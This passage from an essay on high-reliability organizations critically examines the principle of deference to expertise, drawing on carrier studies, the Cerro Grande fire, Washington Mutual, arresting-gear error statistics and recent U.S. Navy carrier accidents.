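In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) wrote about flight decks but focused more on attention than authority. They argued that reliability depends on "heedful interrelating", in which people do their own jobs while paying careful attention to how those jobs fit with everyone else's. For example, a director waving a jet out of the landing area also has to think about the wire and the next aircraft. Heedful interrelating doesn't require an officer to defer to a chief, because both could be very attentive while the officer made all the decisions.

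Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) began the shift toward a principle in *Organizing for High Reliability* by asking what people in reliable organizations do from moment to moment to stop small errors from growing. They named five processes. In the first four, people worry about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to current operations, and prepare to recover from surprises. The fifth, "underspecification of structures", means leaving partly open who will make a decision, so that it can move to whoever has the relevant knowledge.

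That name fits a carrier poorly because it suggests a lack of structure. The Navy assigned posts and drills in advance, and an overlay adds more structure on top of the hierarchy.

The 1999 paper also includes the story of a sailor who reported a lost tool. All the aircraft were grounded as a result, and the sailor received a commendation for reporting it. Weick and colleagues used the story to illustrate worry about failure, not the fifth process. This seems right, because the sailor reported a danger but did not take over anyone's decision.

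Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a management scholar, then wrote *Managing the Unexpected* for a wider audience, with editions in 2001, 2007 and 2015. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a set of slides adapted from the first edition, gives the fifth process as "willingness to organize around expertise". It still mentions tempo, describing hierarchies loosening "especially during high tempo periods". The word "especially" broadens the claim by allowing for some loosening at any time, whereas La Porte and Consolini had reported that rank governed slack periods.

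The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* calls the principle deference to expertise and defines it without mentioning tempo. Authority "migrates to the people with the most expertise, regardless of their rank". As evidence, Weick and Sutcliffe quoted a description of carriers in which decisions "search" for an expert when a problem is unique and the answer has to be accurate. This condition is different from a fast pace, since a strange fault in a parked aircraft is a unique problem even on a quiet night, while a busy day of 200 ordinary landings is routine.

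Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) still discussed the three modes of operation (normal, up-tempo and crisis) in *Managing the Unexpected*, but under resilience rather than deference to expertise. They called the distinction a durable finding and wrote that there is seldom any question about which mode is in effect. La Porte and Consolini had treated identifying the mode as an unsolved problem.

Removing tempo from the definition may have improved it, since people on the carriers also relied on each other's knowledge in slow weeks. But the new wording also left out the formal hierarchy, which in the 1987 account made it easier for officers to take advice. A manager who reads only the later definition could conclude that less hierarchy is always better, but the Berkeley team did not report that.

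### Advice for every organization

Weick and Sutcliffe argued for applying the lessons widely. People in every organization hold beliefs about what can go wrong, take precautions based on them, and overlook small events that do not fit. Trouble therefore starts small almost everywhere, and an office or a factory can benefit from noticing it early. This is a good reason to look for small failures but a weaker one for moving authority around, because a company may lack the drills, shared training and fixed ranks that might have made such shifts safe at sea.

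Their main example in 2007 was the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned burn of 300 acres, and the fire burned more actively than they expected. At three in the morning the burn boss, Mike Powell, asked a dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher would not approve the request until a supervisor came in at seven. The new crew arrived at eleven, and the fire escaped at one in the afternoon. Two days later strong winds drove it toward Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

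Weick and Sutcliffe thought the dispatcher had deferred to authority when the expertise was on the mountain. Powell could see the fire better than anyone at a desk, but he had rated the burn's complexity on the wrong scale because somebody had posted it online by mistake. On the correct scale, the burn would have been moderately to highly complex, and Powell was not qualified to direct a highly complex one. He was right that he needed more people, but it is less clear that everyone should have deferred to him as the expert.

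The crew did have a renowned expert, Paul Gleason, who took over from Powell at ten that morning. The fire still escaped three hours later, partly because the fresh crew was late and the helicopter had arrived without a water bucket. Weick and Sutcliffe also raised the possibility that others on the fire deferred too much to Gleason, watching it less carefully because they assumed he would notice anything important.

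They also warned that experience is not the same as expertise, since people can do the same thing for years and learn little from it. This is a useful correction to the carrier studies, where long service was the main sign of a chief's expertise. It also makes the principle harder to apply, because a new lieutenant can see how long a chief has served but may need to know the trade to judge how much the chief has learned.

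By 2015 the main example was Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in 2008 after lending heavily to risky borrowers. Its chief risk officer warned the executive committee in 2005 that the bank was taking on more risk at the wrong time. Nobody acted on the warning, and he later resigned. The bank then shut his successor out of board meetings.

Washington Mutual's managers should probably have listened to their risk officers, but their situation was very different from a flight deck. The managers had years to decide, and the risk officers wanted their warning taken seriously, not control of the bank's strategy. Weick and Sutcliffe anticipated the complaint that it is easy to find faults in a bank that has already failed. They replied that their principles help people notice such problems while events are still confusing. That reply would be more convincing if they had compared Washington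 Mutual with banks that ignored their risk officers and survived.

### What the landing figures measure

The Enterprise's crew set the arresting gear about a million times with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting, and Rochlin and colleagues put the fleet's rate at about one serious error per million settings. This safety record might seem to supply the missing evidence.

That estimate is at least consistent with their other numbers. A typical deployment involved 8,000 to 10,000 landings and 30,000 to 40,000 settings over six to eight months. At one serious error per million settings, six or seven errors in twenty years would mean about 325,000 settings a year, or roughly nine deployments. A fleet of a dozen or so carriers, each deploying about every eighteen months, would make eight or nine deployments a year.

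If the true rate were one error per million, the Enterprise alone would have such a clean record by chance about 37 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, its record is compatible with even a true rate of three per million. On the Vinson, nobody could recall a reportable incident in the first 70,000 landings, whether minor damage or a lost aircraft. This evidence depends on the crew's memory.

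Even a perfect record would not show that deference to expertise works. Rochlin and colleagues gave these figures in their discussion of redundancy, separately from the passage on authority, and credited cross-checks and the crew's familiarity with each other's jobs. Nobody in the setting procedure hands a decision to a more skilled subordinate, so the procedure could work just as well on a ship whose officers never took a chief's advice about anything else.

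Wrong settings are also a small part of what can go wrong. In a report from the late 1970s, GAO, the US government's audit office, counted 730 aircraft accidents over five and a half years and linked 25 to launches or recoveries on carriers. The causes included damaged arresting gear, a faulty valve, misaligned launch equipment and human error. That rate would mean about 90 such accidents in twenty years, compared with the six or seven serious setting errors that crew members remembered. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions and periods, but setting errors probably accounted for less than a tenth of the total.

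To measure the effect of shifting authority, researchers would need to track individual decisions. They could record who had formal authority over each one, who knew most about the problem, who actually made the decision and how it turned out. They would then need to compare cases where the officer deferred to the expert with similar cases where the officer did not.

Surveys could cover more organizations, but they would have to score deference to expertise separately from the other four practices. People who listen to experts probably also report errors and watch operations closely, so a combined score could not separate the effects of these habits. This requirement applies to tools such as the Safety Organizing Scale, which Vogus and Sutcliffe introduced for hospital nursing units in 2007.

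### Successful cases and the dispute with Perrow

The Berkeley team had no comparison group, which also weakens the case for the principle. Weick and Sutcliffe acknowledged in 2015, citing La Porte, that the three original cases were the best of their class. If chiefs on badly run carriers also took the lead on busy days, deference could not explain why other carriers were run well.

A single working example is enough to weaken Perrow's view that no organization can be centralized and decentralized at once. But advising a hospital or a bank to adopt deference to expertise requires evidence that it causes reliability, and a few successful cases can't provide that. In 1987, Rochlin and colleagues wrote of "causal factors" but admitted that their comparisons with other organizations were far from complete.

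The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a related objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a great success because it had gone through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear war. In the archives he found a series of dangerous near-accidents, including some during the Cuban missile crisis, and he concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than the more optimistic view did. Perrow welcomed the book in a 1994 article and used it to sharpen the contrast between the two schools. La Porte and Rochlin replied the same year that they had set out to describe how some unusual organizations worked, and had not claimed that anyone could eliminate accidents by copying those organizations.

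Sagan's point applies to the carriers, which could have had many unreported near misses despite their clean record. But the cross-checks are supposed to produce corrected errors, and a lost jet is much harder to hide than a false alarm at a missile base. La Porte and Rochlin's reply seems a fair defense of their own research, but it does not support the later principle, which managers are meant to follow.

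Bourrier's 1996 study of maintenance at two American nuclear power plants found that they pursued reliability through different organizational arrangements, which makes it seem less likely that there is a single way to achieve it. Even if both plants respected expertise in their own way, a principle that fits very different arrangements equally well would give managers little guidance about which one to choose.

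### Accidents on the bridge and below deck

The Enterprise had a good landing record but still ran aground on Bishop Rock, which shows that a crew can be reliable at landing aircraft without being equally reliable at everything else. Rochlin and colleagues noted that the accident had a very visible effect on the crew's morale. The bridge ran more formally than the flight deck, which they thought was necessary. That formality may have contributed to the accident, but so may the difficult exercise, and one grounding is not enough evidence to tell whether flatter authority would have helped.

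A more recent carrier deployment supports the same caution. USS Harry S. Truman and the ships with it had four serious accidents between December 2024 and May 2025, during operations against Houthi forces in Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the Navy's findings.

In February 2025 the carrier Truman collided with a merchant ship near the Suez Canal. The Truman was behind schedule, and AP reported that it was moving so fast that it would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop after the crew halted the engines. Investigators mainly blamed the officer in charge of steering, but also faulted the captain and the navigator for not fully realizing the risks. Sailors described a "just get it done" culture. In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues had already called the Navy a "can-do" organization that was reluctant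 to admit it was not ready.

Two months earlier, the cruiser USS Gettysburg had mistaken two of the Truman's jets for missiles, fired at both and shot one down. Fleet Forces Command listed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when somebody, including a superior, is about to make a mistake. It is closer to the authority to halt than to deference to expertise, because the crew needed someone to stop the captain, but not necessarily to take over.

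In April the Truman turned sharply to avoid a missile while sailors were moving a jet in the hangar. Nobody on the bridge had warned them, and the jet slid into the sea when its brakes failed. Weick and Roberts's idea of heedful interrelating fits this accident better than deference to expertise does. The officers on the bridge were probably right to turn, but they also had to think of the people in the hangar.

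The accident in May is the most relevant to the landing figures. A Super Hornet caught the fourth arresting wire, which broke, and the jet went over the side after both aviators ejected. A part that should have held a large connecting pin in place was missing from the machinery below deck. The pin worked its way out over at least 50 landings and then sheared off.

The crew could have set the engine correctly for all of those landings. People listening to the communications net can catch a wrong weight when someone reads it out, but not a missing part. The accident therefore does not contradict the 1987 figures, which cover only one way for a landing to fail.

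It also shows that deference to expertise depends on having experts. Fleet Forces Command listed limited knowledge, insufficient training and too few people among the contributing factors. *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?* (Seck, 2025) reported a finding that the arresting-gear sailors lacked motivation to earn their qualifications. Giving these sailors more authority would not have helped if none of them knew the part was missing.

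But a shortage of knowledge was probably only part of the problem. Maintenance staff struggled to fit their work around flying, and many people named the operational tempo as one of their greatest difficulties. Rear Admiral Sean Bailey, who had commanded the strike group, wrote that people "at all levels of leadership were complicit" in letting the equipment deteriorate. Rochlin and colleagues described a bargaining process in which a maintenance officer would have resisted demands that endangered the equipment. On the Truman, this resistance either did not happen or failed.

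The Truman's experience also complicates the link between tempo and skill. Its crew had been flying almost every day since mid-March. Over several weeks, a high tempo can leave too little time for maintenance and training, even if officers listen to chiefs during each day's flying.

Another arresting-gear accident also had causes outside the setting procedure. After a cable failed on USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, investigators blamed three maintenance sailors and unnecessarily complicated procedures, according to Navy Times' *Horrific cable mishap caused by maintenance errors* (2016). The ship's arresting gear failed again in September 2026 as a Growler, an electronic-warfare jet, was landing. *USS Dwight D. Eisenhower returns to port after aircraft mishap* (Ceder, 2026) reported that eight people were injured, including the two aviators, who ejected into the ocean. The Navy was still investigating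 the cause in early October.
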